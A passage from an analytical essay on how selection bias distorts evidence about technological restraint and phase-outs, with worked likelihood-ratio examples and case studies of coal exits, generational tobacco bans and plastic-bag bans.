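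Maas's evidence also comes from a list he selected by outcome. In comments on other people's research, he describes a longlist of about 160 candidate cases of delay, restraint or abandonment, many of which still need investigation. The description of a podcast interview with him, *Can we pause AI Development?*, refers to case studies of "apparently successful" slowdowns. A list of 160 is long enough to discredit the claim that nobody ever holds back, but it doesn't give the proportion of tempting technologies that people resisted, because nobody has listed the ones they pursued. Maas does not claim to have that proportion. He writes that the record is imperfect but better than national self-interest would predict, and he warns that AI lacks several features that helped in the past, such as a long period of development without a profitable product.

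One of his examples does have a denominator. He reports that states undertook or considered between about 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, so if each programme belonged to a different state, 22 to 29 of them (71 to 76 per cent) ended without a lasting arsenal. The uncertainty about the total hardly affects this result, but the word "considered" might. A government that discussed a bomb for a month and dropped the idea may have left no file, and a generous definition would add many half-hearted programmes that were never likely to produce a weapon. Even so, this is far better evidence than a list of states that gave up. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* treats the same history as a counterexample to the conventional view that powerful technologies inevitably spread. If restraint in general succeeded 75 per cent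 of the time, but writers cited half of the failures and only 5 per cent of the successes, restraint would appear to succeed 23 per cent of the time.

### Whether the two biases conflict

Maas is writing about restraint, and the worry about CFCs and leaded petrol concerns phase-outs, so both can be right. In each case, people forget the outcome that left daily life unchanged. Successful restraint goes unnoticed because nobody had the technology to begin with, whereas failed restraint produces a new weapon or product that everyone notices. People notice a successful phase-out because something familiar disappears from the shops, but after a stalled one they go on buying what they bought before. Forgetting these outcomes can make restraint look rarer than it is and phase-outs look more successful than they are.

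The explanation has limits. A stalled attempt can stay in the news for decades if its opponents keep fighting, as in climate politics, while a completed phase-out may be forgotten within a generation because nobody still argues about it. Repeals are also dramatic, and American Prohibition, which ended in 1933, is probably more famous than any successful ban on a chemical. The evidence still suggests that the phase-outs people cite to reassure others are likely to be biased towards success, but a campaigner's list of broken promises will be biased towards failure. The evidence is not enough to estimate a/b for phase-outs.

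Lists that mix different kinds of cases are even harder to interpret. Heninger's cases and the AI Impacts collection are mainly about restraint, where successes tend to disappear from the record, but they also include withdrawals of technologies already in use. A total that combines the two kinds contains two biases, which may not cancel out.

### What a hand-picked list is worth as evidence

Statisticians measure how strongly evidence favours one hypothesis over another with a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the first hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the second is true. A ratio of 1 means the evidence favours neither.

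Suppose that there have been 120 attempted phase-outs, each with the same independent chance of success, and that a doubter who knows the outcomes presents six successes. He could do this whenever at least six attempts had succeeded. That is practically certain if the success rate is 50 per cent. If the rate is 10 per cent, one would expect twelve successes, and the chance of at least six is still 98.4 per cent. He is therefore about 1.02 times as likely to have six successes to present at the higher rate as at the lower one. Someone who began by thinking the two rates equally likely should now give the higher one a probability of 50.4 per cent.

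If the doubter had drawn the six cases at random before looking at the outcomes, they would be strong evidence for the higher success rate. Six successes in six random attempts are 15,625 times as likely at the higher rate (0.5 to the sixth power) as at the lower one (0.1 to the sixth power).

| Evidence | Probability if half succeed | Probability if a tenth succeed | Factor in favour of the higher rate |
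|---|---|---|---|
| Six successes picked from 120 attempts | Almost 100% | 98.4% | 1.02 |
| Six successes in six random draws | 1.6% | 0.0001% | 15,625 |
| Three successes in twelve random draws | 5.4% | 8.5% | 0.63 |

Three successes in twelve random draws look much less impressive than six out of six hand-picked cases, but they are more informative. They slightly favour a true success rate of 10 per cent over one of 50 per cent, since the result is 0.63 times as likely at the higher rate. Someone who started at even odds between the two would now give the higher rate a 39 per cent probability. A rate of 25 per cent, which neither side had proposed, fits the sample about three times as well as 10 per cent does and nearly five times as well as 50 per cent. The draws have to come from all attempts, though, because a random sample of the cases people remember reproduces any bias in their memory.

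A hand-picked list can still be evidence if it is long enough. If the doubter could name twenty completed phase-outs out of the 120 attempts, the factor would rise to about 64, because a success rate of 10 per cent would seldom produce twenty. But the calculation depends on knowing that there were 120 attempts. If there had been 1,200, a success rate of 10 per cent would have produced about 120 successes, and naming twenty would again prove almost nothing. The figure of 120 is only an illustration, and the actual number of attempts must be well above it if each country counts separately.

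Citing coal, tobacco and single-use plastics in reply to the doubter is equally weak evidence, because 120 attempts would almost certainly include six failures whether a tenth of them had succeeded or half.

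## Coal: national phase-outs and continued global use

Britain closed its last coal-fired power station on 1 October 2024, nine years after its government announced it would phase out coal power. In 2025 the world used more coal than in any previous year. Coal can therefore be accurately cited as a success when counting countries, or as a failure when treating the world as a single case. The national cases also need checking, because a country can stop burning coal without its government having set out to do so, and a government can keep its pledge but change the date.

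### Record use worldwide

The International Energy Agency's (IEA) *Coal Mid-Year Update 2026* (2026) puts world coal demand at 8.84 billion tonnes in 2025, 0.3 per cent more than in 2024. Demand grew by more than 16 per cent between 2020 and 2024, according to the agency's *Coal Mid-Year Update 2025* (2025), although the pandemic had lowered the 2020 figure. The IEA's *Global coal demand has reached a plateau and may well decline slightly* (2025), published in December, forecasts a small fall by the end of the decade.

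War in the Middle East disrupted the early part of that forecast by cutting shipments of liquefied natural gas through the Strait of Hormuz. Gas prices rose, and power companies that own both gas and coal plants burned more coal. The IEA now expects coal demand to rise 1.2 per cent in 2026, to 8.94 billion tonnes. If tensions ease, it expects 8.91 billion tonnes in 2027, still above the 2025 figure.

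China uses more than 56 per cent of the world's coal, and its power stations alone burn about a third of the world total. A dozen small countries could stop using coal without visibly changing global consumption.

Comparing Britain's exit with world demand also mixes coal-fired electricity, which Britain ended, with total coal use, which includes steel, cement and chemicals. Power stations account for about two thirds of world demand. The next table separates the measures for 2025. Its figures for coal demand come from the IEA, and those for power stations come from Global Energy Monitor's *Boom and Bust Coal 2026* (2026), an annual survey by a group that tracks coal plants and supports the movement for clean energy.

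| Change in 2025 | World | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity of coal power stations | +3.5% | +6% | +3.8% |
| Electricity generated from coal | −0.6% | −1.2% | −2.9% |
| Coal used for all purposes | +0.3% | No change | −1% |

China and India built more coal plants but ran their plants less, because wind and solar power met most or all of the growth in demand. Chinese plants produced 52 per cent of their maximum output, down from 56 per cent a year earlier. Judging by electricity generation, a retreat from coal appears to be beginning, but the added capacity would allow either country to reverse it.

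Continued global coal use does not count as a failed worldwide phase-out in the sense used here, which requires a dated decision or target. UN climate talks have called on countries to speed up the "phase-down" of unabated coal power, meaning plants that do not capture their carbon dioxide, but have set no end date, whereas the Montreal Protocol set dates for CFCs. People who call coal a global failure are judging it by what the climate requires. That is a fair test, but it does not measure whether governments did what they had decided to do.

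### National exits and moving deadlines

Six European countries have stopped burning coal for electricity since the Paris climate agreement, according to *Europe's Coal Exit* (2026), a tracker run by the campaign network Beyond Fossil Fuels. They are Belgium (2016), Austria and Sweden (2020), Portugal (2021), Britain (2024) and Ireland (2025).

Of the six countries, only Britain, Portugal and Ireland are clear cases of a completed attempt, in which the government set a date and the country met it. Belgium had no official goal, and its ageing plants closed one after another under European pollution rules. In Sweden, the operator of the last plant chose the closing date. An Austrian minister announced in January 2018 that coal power would end by 2020, but the government left the goal out of its energy strategy and took no measures to reach it.

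Even Britain's success owes much to earlier events. North Sea gas had displaced much of its coal power in the 1990s, and a carbon tax on power plants began in 2013, two years before the government announced the phase-out. The nine years from announcement to closure were the end of a decline that took more than half a century.

Governments have often changed the phase-out date where coal plants are still running. The table shows the three completed attempts and the nine European countries in the tracker that have yet to phase out coal and have postponed doing so at least once.

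| Country | First target (year announced) | Earliest date ever planned | Exit, or target in March 2026 | Compared with first target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portugal | 2030 (2017) | 2021 | Left in 2021 | 9 years early |
| Britain | 2025 (2015) | 2024 | Left in 2024 | 1 year early |
| Ireland | 2025 (2018) | 2025 | Left in 2025 | On time |
| Slovakia | 2030 (2019) | 2023 | 2026 | 4 years early |
| Greece | 2028 (2019) | 2025 | 2026 | 2 years early |
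| Hungary | 2030 (2019) | 2025 | 2029 | 1 year early |
| Romania | 2032 (2021) | 2030 | 2032 | Same |
| Spain | 2030 (2021) | 2025 | 2030 | Same |
| North Macedonia | 2027 (2021) | 2027 | 2030 | 3 years late |
| France | 2023 (2016) | 2022 | 2027 | 4 years late |
| Montenegro | 2035 (2021) | 2035 | 2040 | 5 years late |
| Italy | 2025 (2017) | 2025 | 2038 | 13 years late |

All nine countries that postponed their exits are now behind their most ambitious date, but only four are behind their first target. Spain brought its exit forward by five years and later moved it back by five, so a news search would find a postponement even though the original date still stands. A researcher has to choose which date defines the attempt before looking at the outcomes. The remaining nine exits are still under way, and the dates may move again.

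Italy has the worst record in the table by deadline, but it has almost stopped using coal for electricity. Parliament approved the delay to 2038 in an energy bill during the price shock that followed the Iran war, as Hughes (2026) reported for Euronews. Coal had supplied only 1.1 per cent of the country's electricity in the previous year, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *Italy may revive coal plants if gas price hits EUR 70*, and the four remaining coal plants were on standby.

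Countries can also reverse a coal phase-out. In June 2022, when Austria feared losing Russian gas, its government ordered the operator of a closed coal plant to prepare it for emergency use. The plant never restarted, partly because the government lacked the two-thirds majority it needed in parliament. Someone compiling a list of successful phase-outs that summer might have removed Austria and then had to restore it later.

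Coal phase-outs look less successful when counted by plant than by country. Global Energy Monitor found that nearly 70 per cent of the coal units due to retire worldwide in 2025 did not. In the European Union, many of the delays dated from the energy crisis of 2022 and 2023. In the United States, federal emergency orders kept five plants open.

American operators had planned to retire 8.5 gigawatts of coal capacity in 2025, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *U.S. coal-fired generating capacity retired in 2025*. They retired 2.6 gigawatts, delayed 4.8 and cancelled plans for 1.1. So 69 per cent of the planned capacity missed its retirement date, but operators had cancelled retirement for only 13 per cent. (Global Energy Monitor gives 59 per cent for missed American retirements, perhaps because it uses a different list of planned closures.) Counting every missed date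 as a failure therefore gives a failure rate for these plants more than five times as high as counting only cancellations.

### Pledges under the Powering Past Coal Alliance

The Powering Past Coal Alliance brings together many of these national promises. Its declaration commits governments to restraint, by building no new unabated coal plants, and to a phase-out, by closing existing ones by 2030 in the European Union and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and by 2040 elsewhere.

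*Powering Past Coal Alliance* (Hoppe and Scheewel, 2026) counts 65 national governments among the Alliance's members, but these countries produce only 11 per cent of the world's coal power. China and India have not joined and have no plans to phase out coal. The first countries to join tended to have effective governments and little coal in their electricity supply.

Members of the Powering Past Coal Alliance have reduced coal's share of their electricity faster, on average, than non-members. The Alliance may deserve some credit, but governments that find a phase-out easy are also more likely to promise one. Some members had no coal use left to phase out. The Alliance's own *The United States heads a group of countries making new commitments* acknowledges that Cyprus has never burned coal and that Iceland stopped in 1951.

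The cases of Germany and Morocco suggest that joining the Alliance matters in some places and not in others. Germany joined in 2019, in the same month that the Alliance began admitting governments still working on their plans, according to Clean Energy Wire. The next year it passed a law ending coal power by 2038, eight years after the Alliance's deadline. A later government wanted to bring the date forward to 2030 but did not, and Hoppe and Scheewel conclude that membership did not speed up the exit. When Morocco joined in 2023, it got more than 60 per cent of its electricity from coal and had no end date. Two years later it adopted an end date of 2040, on condition that it receives enough international support. Experts attribute that decision directly to its membership.

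South Korea joined in November 2025. According to Solutions for Our Climate's *Latest additions build momentum for ambition on the coal-to-clean transition in Belem*, 40 of the country's 61 coal plants are to close by 2040, and the government has yet to set dates for the other 21. Some accounts incorrectly describe this as a commitment to end coal power by 2040.

Membership of the Alliance is also poor evidence that a country is still trying to phase out coal, because a government can reverse its policy without leaving. The United States joined the Alliance in December 2023 without giving an end date for coal, although other Biden administration measures pointed to 2035 (Fortune, 2023). The next administration ordered coal plants to stay open, and American coal use rose by more than 9.5 per cent in 2025. The administration also withdrew from the Just Energy Transition Partnerships, through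 which rich countries help South Africa, Indonesia and Vietnam move away from coal (Cocks, Guarascio and Nangoy, *Exclusive-US withdraws from plan to help major global polluters move from coal*). Those partnerships are separate from the Alliance, and Hoppe and Scheewel still listed the United States as a member in June 2026.

Elsewhere the retreat is easier to miss because no parliament voted to repeal anything. China had earlier committed to "gradually phasing down" coal consumption, but the five-year plan it released in early 2026 uses the phrase "promoting a peak", as Global Energy Monitor points out.

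### How fast countries have moved away from a fuel

In *Historical precedents and feasibility of rapid coal and gas decline*, Vinichenko, Cherp and Jewell (2021) took a much wider sample than the usual list of phase-outs. To find out whether coal and gas had ever declined as fast as climate scenarios require, they searched the electricity statistics of 105 countries, five world regions and the world as a whole for ten-year periods between 1960 and 2018 in which the use of coal, oil or gas fell. Countries entered the sample once their electricity supply passed 10 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year, roughly what Costa Rica uses.

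They measured each fall against the size of the whole electricity system:

rate of decline = (F₀ − F₁) / ((T₀ + T₁) / 2)

F₀ and F₁ are the electricity generated from the fuel at the start and end of the decade, and T₀ and T₁ are total supply at the same dates. Suppose a country's total supply grows from 90 to 110 TWh while its coal power drops from 30 to 10 TWh. Coal power has fallen by two thirds, but the rate of decline is 20 per cent, because the 20 TWh lost is a fifth of average supply. The measure shows how much electricity the country had to replace or do without. It is a poor guide to how complete a phase-out was, since a country that got 4 per cent of its power from coal and gave it all up would score about 4 per cent.

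Vinichenko and colleagues found 245 declines. They added the pledges that some countries had made under the Alliance, then kept the 147 episodes and pledges in which a fuel declined by more than 5 per cent of supply in a decade, because they considered smaller declines too slight to signal a real shift. They then focused on 43 historical cases in larger systems: 37 national declines in systems above 100 TWh a year, five regional declines and one worldwide. Several countries appear more than once among the 37, with Britain and Ukraine appearing five times each.

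Large systems changed more slowly. Of the 11 declines above 30 per cent, ten took place in systems smaller than 50 TWh a year. The exception was British coal between 2007 and 2017. The table lists some of the fastest declines for systems of different sizes.

| System | Fuel and decade | Decline, as a share of supply | Main replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azerbaijan (19 TWh a year) | Oil, 1999–2009 | 64% | Gas |
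| Britain (375 TWh) | Coal, 2007–2017 | 30% | Renewables |
| United States (4,352 TWh) | Coal, 2008–2018 | 19% | Gas |
| OECD countries together (9,591 TWh) | Coal, 2008–2018 | 11% | Renewables |
| World (8,941 TWh at the time) | Oil, 1977–1987 | 5% | Coal |

The only notable worldwide decline identified was in oil use after the oil crises of the 1970s, when power companies replaced oil mainly with coal.

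Vinichenko and colleagues attribute the faster declines in small systems to their uniformity. A small system may have a handful of plants, one regulator and one set of interests, so a new gas field or a tax affects nearly all of it at once. In a large country, some regions have old plants and others new ones, and some have mines whose workers and owners resist closure, so a cause that ends coal in one region may not affect the next. Small countries also outnumber large ones, so chance alone would produce more extreme values among them, but Vinichenko and colleagues tested for this and concluded that it did not account for the pattern. Fast growth in demand also slows decline, since new power stations must meet the added demand before they can replace existing plants.

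The 43 cases are probably the best available guide to how quickly a fuel can decline. The Alliance's pledges are within the range that countries of similar size have achieved. But in half of the scenarios that limit warming to 1.5°C, coal in Asia declines faster than in any of these cases.

The sample gives no success rate, however, because Vinichenko and colleagues selected declines that happened, whether or not anyone had intended them. The data would include a country that switched to cheaper gas without any target, but not one where the government set a target and coal use then rose. The supplementary data show that, of the 11 fastest declines, those in North Korea, Belarus and Syria came mainly from a collapse in electricity demand. Syria's was a wartime decline in oil use, not a successful phase-out. Falling demand was also the main cause in seven of the 43 larger cases, all of them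 in the former Soviet Union.

The threshold also excludes some real successes. For example, a deliberate and complete exit from a fuel that supplied 4 per cent of electricity is not counted, because the threshold is 5 per cent. The 147 cases therefore cannot be used as the numerator of a success rate, nor the 245 declines as its denominator. Some episodes also overlap or share a cause, as discussed in the later section on incomplete lists.

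### Displacement across borders

A national phase-out may reduce coal use less globally than it does domestically. If a country stops buying coal, the price may fall and buyers elsewhere may use more. The country may also import electricity, steel or other goods that foreign producers make with coal. In both cases, part of the coal use is displaced, meaning it moves abroad instead of ending.

If a country cuts its coal use by 10 million tonnes and other countries use 3 million tonnes more as a result, displacement is 30 per cent and world use falls by 7 million tonnes. Displacement is difficult to measure because it depends on an estimate of how much coal the other countries would have used if the first country had not made the cut.

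In Denmark, coal power fell by 36 per cent of supply between 2007 and 2017, while electricity imports rose by 19 per cent of supply, according to data from Vinichenko and colleagues. Imports could have replaced about half of the lost coal power. That is an upper limit on how much coal generation moved abroad, because some or all of the imported electricity may have come from dams, wind farms or nuclear plants.

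Indonesia is a possible example of coal use moving abroad through trade in goods. Its coal fleet grew by 7 per cent in 2025, and Global Energy Monitor links a quarter of that growth to power plants that supply nickel and aluminium processing. Countries without coal power can buy those metals. But nobody has shown that the smelting moved to Indonesia because another country gave up coal, and Indonesia's nickel deposits are an obvious alternative explanation.

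The evidence for the effect through prices is indirect. *Global coal demand set to increase this year amid Middle East conflict* (IEA, 2026) explains that the loss of gas shipments through the Strait of Hormuz raised coal use in Europe, Japan, South Korea and China, even though almost no coal passes through the strait. Power companies evidently respond when distant events change fuel prices. They would presumably also burn more coal if another country's exit made it cheaper, but the size of that increase can't be inferred from a gas shortage.

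A country's exit from coal may also encourage others to follow. Hoppe and Scheewel credit the Alliance with making dated phase-out targets normal, and the number of countries planning or building new coal plants fell from 75 in 2014 to 32 in 2025. Cheaper wind and solar power would also explain much of that fall. If imitation lowers coal use elsewhere by more than cheaper coal raises it, a national exit reduces world use by more than the country's own cut.

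Displacement could therefore mean that national successes reduce world coal use by much less than they appear to, though its size remains uncertain. But it is a poor explanation for record world use. In 2025 American consumption grew by about 36 million tonnes, more than the net increase for the whole world, and the IEA attributes this rise to strong electricity demand, higher gas prices and government support. Even displacement of 100 per cent would only have kept world use constant, so the growth of more than 16 per cent between 2020 and 2024 must have had other causes.

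## Tobacco and single-use plastics: partial, stalled and repealed bans

People worldwide still use tobacco and single-use plastics, as they do coal, despite decades of government efforts to curb them. A list of phase-outs should not count either as a single failure, because governments have passed many separate laws against each, with different aims and results. Bhutan banned tobacco sales in 2004 and legalised them again in 2021. Britain has passed a ban that starts in 2027. On the Honduran island of Guanaja, a ban on plastic bags reportedly eliminated them.

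Many of the laws were not meant to end a use. A phase-out here means ending a use or cutting it sharply, but "sharply" is open to interpretation. The coding below therefore counts a law as an attempted phase-out only if it was meant to end a use, at least for a defined product, place or group of buyers. It excludes taxes, health warnings and targets for modest cuts, which are policies to reduce use.

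### Tobacco use since 2000

The World Health Organization (WHO) based its latest estimates of tobacco use on 2,034 national surveys. It estimates that 33.1 per cent of people aged 15 and over used tobacco in 2000, 26.2 per cent in 2010 and 19.5 per cent in 2024 (WHO, 2025). A WHO press release (2025) gives the number of users as 1.38 billion in 2000 and 1.2 billion in 2024. The share of people using tobacco therefore fell by 41 per cent between 2000 and 2024, but the number of users fell by only 13 per cent.

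Population growth explains the gap, because

users = number of adults × share of adults who use tobacco

This equation needs unadjusted shares, because WHO adjusts the shares above to a standard mix of ages to make countries comparable. The unadjusted shares are 32.3 per cent in 2000 and 19.7 per cent in 2024. Dividing the number of users by these shares gives about 4.3 billion adults in 2000 (1.38 billion divided by 0.323) and 6.1 billion in 2024. The adult population therefore grew by 43 per cent while the unadjusted share fell by 39 per cent. Multiplying 1.43 by 0.61 gives 0.87, hence the 13 per cent fall in users. If the adult population had stayed at its 2000 size, the 2024 share would give about 840 million users.

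The share of adults who smoke is the better test of tobacco policy, because health ministries can influence whether an adult smokes but not how many adults there are. The number of users tracks the harm more closely. Tobacco kills more than 7 million people a year, according to WAM's *WHO urges governments to protect young people from addiction to tobacco* (2026).

Even official statements confuse the number of tobacco users with the share of people who use tobacco. The press release describes a fall of 120 million users since 2010 as a 27 per cent drop, but 120 million is only 9 per cent of the 1.32 billion people who used tobacco in 2010. The 27 per cent figure matches the projected fall in the share between 2010 and 2025. PAHO's *WHO tobacco trends report* quotes a WHO official as saying that nearly 20 per cent of adults use "tobacco and nicotine products", although the estimate covers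 only tobacco.

WHO's estimate leaves out e-cigarettes and nicotine pouches, so a smoker who switches entirely to either counts as having given up tobacco. About 160 countries have no specific rules on pouches, according to WAM, and pouch sales are growing quickly. The switch is a success if the aim was to end smoking, but not if it was to end nicotine addiction, because the companies have replaced one nicotine product with another, much as refrigerator makers replaced CFCs with HFCs.

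The 2024 figure is also less certain than it looks. The database had only four surveys from that year when it closed, so most countries' estimates extend earlier trends. WHO recalculates the whole series each round and warns against comparing estimates from different rounds. Far more evidence supports the long decline since 2000.

### A target to reduce use

WHO's member states set a target of cutting the share of adults who use tobacco by 30 per cent between 2010 and 2025, to 18.3 per cent. WHO projects 19.2 per cent for 2025, a cut of 27 per cent, and expects the world to reach the target around 2028. Women had met it by 2020, but on current trends men will not do so before 2031. Most countries' 2025 surveys will not be available until at least 2028, so nobody can yet check the projection.

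Progress varies widely by region and country. In WHO's South-East Asia region, the share of people using tobacco fell from 54.1 per cent in 2000 to 23.4 per cent in 2024. In its Western Pacific region, WHO projects a cut of 12 per cent between 2010 and 2025. Sixty-one countries are on track to meet the target of a 30 per cent cut, while tobacco use is rising in 12.

The target was not very demanding. On WHO's present estimates, the share had fallen by 21 per cent between 2000 and 2010. Fifteen more years at the same pace would have cut it by 30 per cent, since 0.79 to the power of 1.5 is 0.70. The target therefore amounted to keeping up the existing pace, and the world fell slightly behind. (The officials who set it were working from older estimates and may have thought it more ambitious.)

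If the world had met the target in full, more than a billion people would still have used tobacco. Countries adopted the main treaty, the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, in 2003, and it now has 182 members. It commits them to measures such as higher taxes, advertising bans and help for people who want to quit, but sets no date for ending sales. Neither the target nor the treaty was an attempt to phase out tobacco, so the 1.2 billion people who still use it are not evidence that such an attempt failed.

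### Laws meant to end tobacco sales

In 2004, Bhutan's National Assembly banned the sale of tobacco throughout the country. People could still bring in limited amounts for their own use if they paid duty, and smugglers supplied others from India. In August 2020, when the pandemic had closed the border, the government let state-owned duty-free shops sell tobacco to discourage smuggling that might bring in the virus. Parliament made sales legal again in 2021. The ban was still in force after ten years but gone by twenty, so a researcher's finding would depend on when they checked.

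Other countries have chosen to end sales more slowly through a generational ban, which permanently prohibits selling tobacco to anyone born on or after a set date. New Zealand passed one in December 2022 for everyone born from 1 January 2009. The same law would have cut the number of shops allowed to sell tobacco by about nine tenths and required manufacturers to remove most of the nicotine from cigarettes. The coalition government formed after the October 2023 election repealed all three measures in February 2024, before any had taken effect. The episode is evidence about how long such laws last, but it can't show whether a generational ban would reduce smoking.

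The Maldives introduced a generational tobacco ban on 1 November 2025. It prohibits anyone born on or after 1 January 2007, including tourists, from buying or using tobacco in the country. The ban is too recent to judge its effects.

Britain's ban received royal assent on 29 April 2026, according to the UK government's *Tobacco and Vapes Bill becomes law* (2026). It makes it illegal to sell tobacco to anyone born on or after 1 January 2009, the same cutoff New Zealand had chosen. The sales ban starts on 1 January 2027, according to the NHS's *What is the new law on tobacco* (2024, updated November 2026). Until then, the law has passed but its sales ban is not in force, as was the case with New Zealand's law when parliament repealed it. The British law has broader political support than New Zealand's did. A Conservative prime minister, Rishi Sunak, proposed it in October 2023, and the Labour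 government elected the next year carried it through.

The British law is meant to end smoking over a lifetime. Rigley, in *Last generation of smokers*, reports modelling by the government, which sponsored the law. It projects that the number of smokers aged 14 and over will fall from 5.5 million in 2023 to about 700,000 in 2056, and to fewer than 1,000 by the turn of the next century. Even if these projections prove accurate, a researcher using a twenty-year limit would find the phase-out incomplete, and one who didn't count it as complete until no one smoked would have to wait until about 2100.

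Generational bans are partly phase-out and partly restraint. For the country as a whole, the law withdraws an entrenched product. For each person it affects, it works more like restraint, since most of them have not yet become regular smokers and existing adult customers lose nothing. That makes the law easier to pass, but it also leaves decades in which a later parliament can repeal it. Even a small risk of repeal in each parliament can add up to a large one over a seventy-year phase-out. If every newly elected British parliament had a 5 per cent chance of repealing the ban, and there were fifteen elections between 2027 and 2100, the chance of the ban surviving them all would be 0.95 to the power of 15, or 46 per cent. The 5 per cent is invented, and the true risk probably falls as fewer voters smoke.

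### Plastic production and the UN treaty talks

Single-use plastics are items such as bags, bottles, cups and food packaging that people use once and discard. The UN Environment Programme's (UNEP's) *Single-Use Plastics* (2018) reviews the laws against them. An accompanying factsheet with the same title puts world plastic production in 2015 at 400 million tonnes, of which 36 per cent, or about 144 million tonnes, was packaging. Packaging waste that year came to 141 million tonnes. The OECD, whose methods differ from UNEP's, estimates that the world used 460 million tonnes of plastic in 2019 and generated 353 million tonnes of plastic waste.

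No worldwide agreement limits plastic production. In March 2022 the UN Environment Assembly, which includes all UN member states, decided to negotiate a binding treaty covering plastics from production to disposal, and allowed two years for the talks. EIN Presswire's *Intergovernmental Negotiating Committee on Plastic Pollution* lists the sessions that followed in Uruguay, France, Kenya and Canada, and a fifth session that has so far taken three meetings. Delegates failed to agree in Busan, South Korea, in late 2024 and again in Geneva in August 2025. The chair then resigned. The third meeting, on 7 February 2026, lasted one day and dealt only with electing officers and other organisational business.

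The new chair, Julio Cordano, has since held informal talks in Nairobi and Bangkok. The Bangkok meeting ended on 30 September 2026 with countries still divided over production, chemicals, money and implementation, according to News' *Bangkok talks seek to bridge divisions over global plastics treaty* (2026). Formal negotiations resume in March 2027, and Cordano thinks they could produce a deal then, according to the headline of CNA's *Plastic treaty talks chair sees deal possible in March* (2026). Jendrischik (2026), in *Plastikabkommen*, a German article of 26 November, still describes the talks as stuck and centred on a dispute over a production ceiling.

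A treaty might not contain such a ceiling. In The New Indian Express' *Plastic production, chemicals remain on negotiating table, says INC Chair*, Cordano insists that countries remain free to raise production. In Packaging Insights' *New UN Global Plastics Treaty document omits accountability mechanisms, NGO warns*, a specialist at the Environmental Investigation Agency complains about the informal document guiding the talks, saying that negotiators have weakened, bracketed or removed every provision on the scale of production. Brackets mark wording that countries have not agreed on, and here they surround a sentence calling present levels of production and consumption unsustainable. The agency campaigns for limits on new plastic, but anyone can check its claim about the brackets against the document.

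The talks have missed their own deadline for writing a treaty. But as with coal, governments have set no worldwide end date, so the attempts that can be coded as cases are national and local.

### UNEP's count of bans and levies

UNEP's review covers more than 140 national and local measures that had come into force, mostly bans on plastic bags or levies on them, usually of a few cents a bag. It is one of the few documents to record how a whole set of such measures turned out, including the ones that went badly.

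About 30 per cent of the measures brought a dramatic drop in plastic pollution or bag use within a year. Another 20 per cent had little or no effect. For the remaining 50 per cent, UNEP found no information on impact.

UNEP is inconsistent about what these percentages are shares of. The opening summary could mean that, of the countries with data, 30 per cent had large drops and 20 per cent had little or no change, which would leave half of those countries unaccounted for. The conclusions and a chart show that the 30 per cent is a share of all cases. However, the chart is labelled as covering national measures, while the text includes local ones. The percentages are best treated as approximate.

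Among the measures with a known result, 60 per cent worked, because 30 is 60 per cent of 50. For all the measures together, the success rate depends on the half that nobody measured. If q is the share of those that worked, then

overall success rate = 30% + 50% × q

The success rate could be anywhere from 30 per cent, if none of the unevaluated measures worked, to 80 per cent, if they all did. It is 60 per cent only if the unevaluated measures worked as often as the evaluated ones.

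UNEP says results are missing because some measures were too recent and some countries had no system for monitoring them. Researchers can return to the recent bans later, but waiting doesn't help where nobody monitors a ban. Unmonitored bans may also be less likely to have worked, since a government that does not count bags may not inspect shops either. If that guess is right, 60 per cent is probably too high for the unmonitored group.

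Missing data are a much smaller problem for WHO's tobacco estimates than for UNEP. WHO could estimate trends for 166 of its 194 member states, and assumed that the other 28 resembled similar countries. The 166 hold 97 per cent of the world's population, so even a poor assumption about the rest would barely change the total. UNEP would have had to make the same kind of assumption for half its cases.

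The review's foreword shows how quickly missing results are overlooked. It praises Rwanda and Kenya for their bag bans and credits Kenya with helping to clear its national parks of plastic. Yet the review's country table lists the impact of Kenya's ban, then less than a year old, as "Information not available".

The same table suggests that outright bans did worse than the overall count implies. It lists 25 national bag bans in 24 African countries, some limited to thin bags or combined with a levy. It has no information on the impact of 11 of these bans, and UNEP says only that enforcement of Ethiopia's is unclear. The other 13 fall roughly into the following groups.

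| Result described by UNEP | Number | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| Bags or the problems they caused largely gone | 3 | Eritrea, Rwanda, Morocco (2016 ban) |
| Partly successful | 1 | Morocco (2009 ban on black bags) |
| Worked at first, then bags returned | 2 | Gambia, South Africa |
| Smuggling, weak enforcement or no implementation | 7 | Cameroon, Guinea-Bissau, Mali, Niger, Tanzania, Uganda, Zimbabwe |

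Only three of the 13 bans are clear successes, and the evidence for Morocco's is the government's statement that people had virtually stopped using plastic bags, made in a year when officials seized 421 tonnes of them. The sample is small and from one continent, and weak administration may explain the poor record better than any flaw in bans themselves. But some of the best results elsewhere in the review come from levies, including those in Ireland, Belgium and Greece, so a count that mixes levies with bans is weaker evidence about attempts to end a use than its size suggests.

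UNEP published the review in 2018, when many of the laws were only a year or two old. Costa Rica, for instance, had announced in June 2017 that it would phase out all single-use plastics by 2021. A list of attempts needs dated targets like this one, but the review could not include the outcome because it came out three years before the deadline.

### Measured results

Ireland has the most impressive national figure. In 2002 it introduced a charge of 15 euro cents a bag, and within a year plastic bag use had fallen by over 90 per cent. The government set the charge at more than six times what shoppers were willing to pay, according to a survey it had commissioned. The levy aimed to hold consumption to 21 bags per person per year, not to end it. By the strict definition, it is therefore a very successful reduction policy but not a completed phase-out.

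The clearest success for a ban comes from a much smaller place, the three main Bay Islands of Honduras, which banned plastic bags in 2016. The ban followed a year's notice, and campaigners went door to door giving each household two reusable bags. Guanaja eliminated plastic bags, while use fell by 80 per cent on Utila and by 50 per cent on Roatán. The same policy could therefore be coded as completed or partial depending on the island. The results date from the first year or so, and Guanaja's mayor was among those who supplied UNEP with data and case studies, so a later independent check would be valuable.

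A large fall in the first year doesn't always last. South Africa banned bags thinner than 30 microns in 2003 and put a levy on thicker ones. Consumption dropped and then rose again, and UNEP attributes the rise to poor enforcement. Bangladesh's 2002 ban on polyethylene bags was well received, but use was increasing some years later because officials did not enforce the ban and shoppers had no cheap alternative. Rwanda's 2008 ban, by contrast, first created a black market, and paper bags replaced plastic ones only over time. A researcher who looked only at the first year could have misclassified all three.

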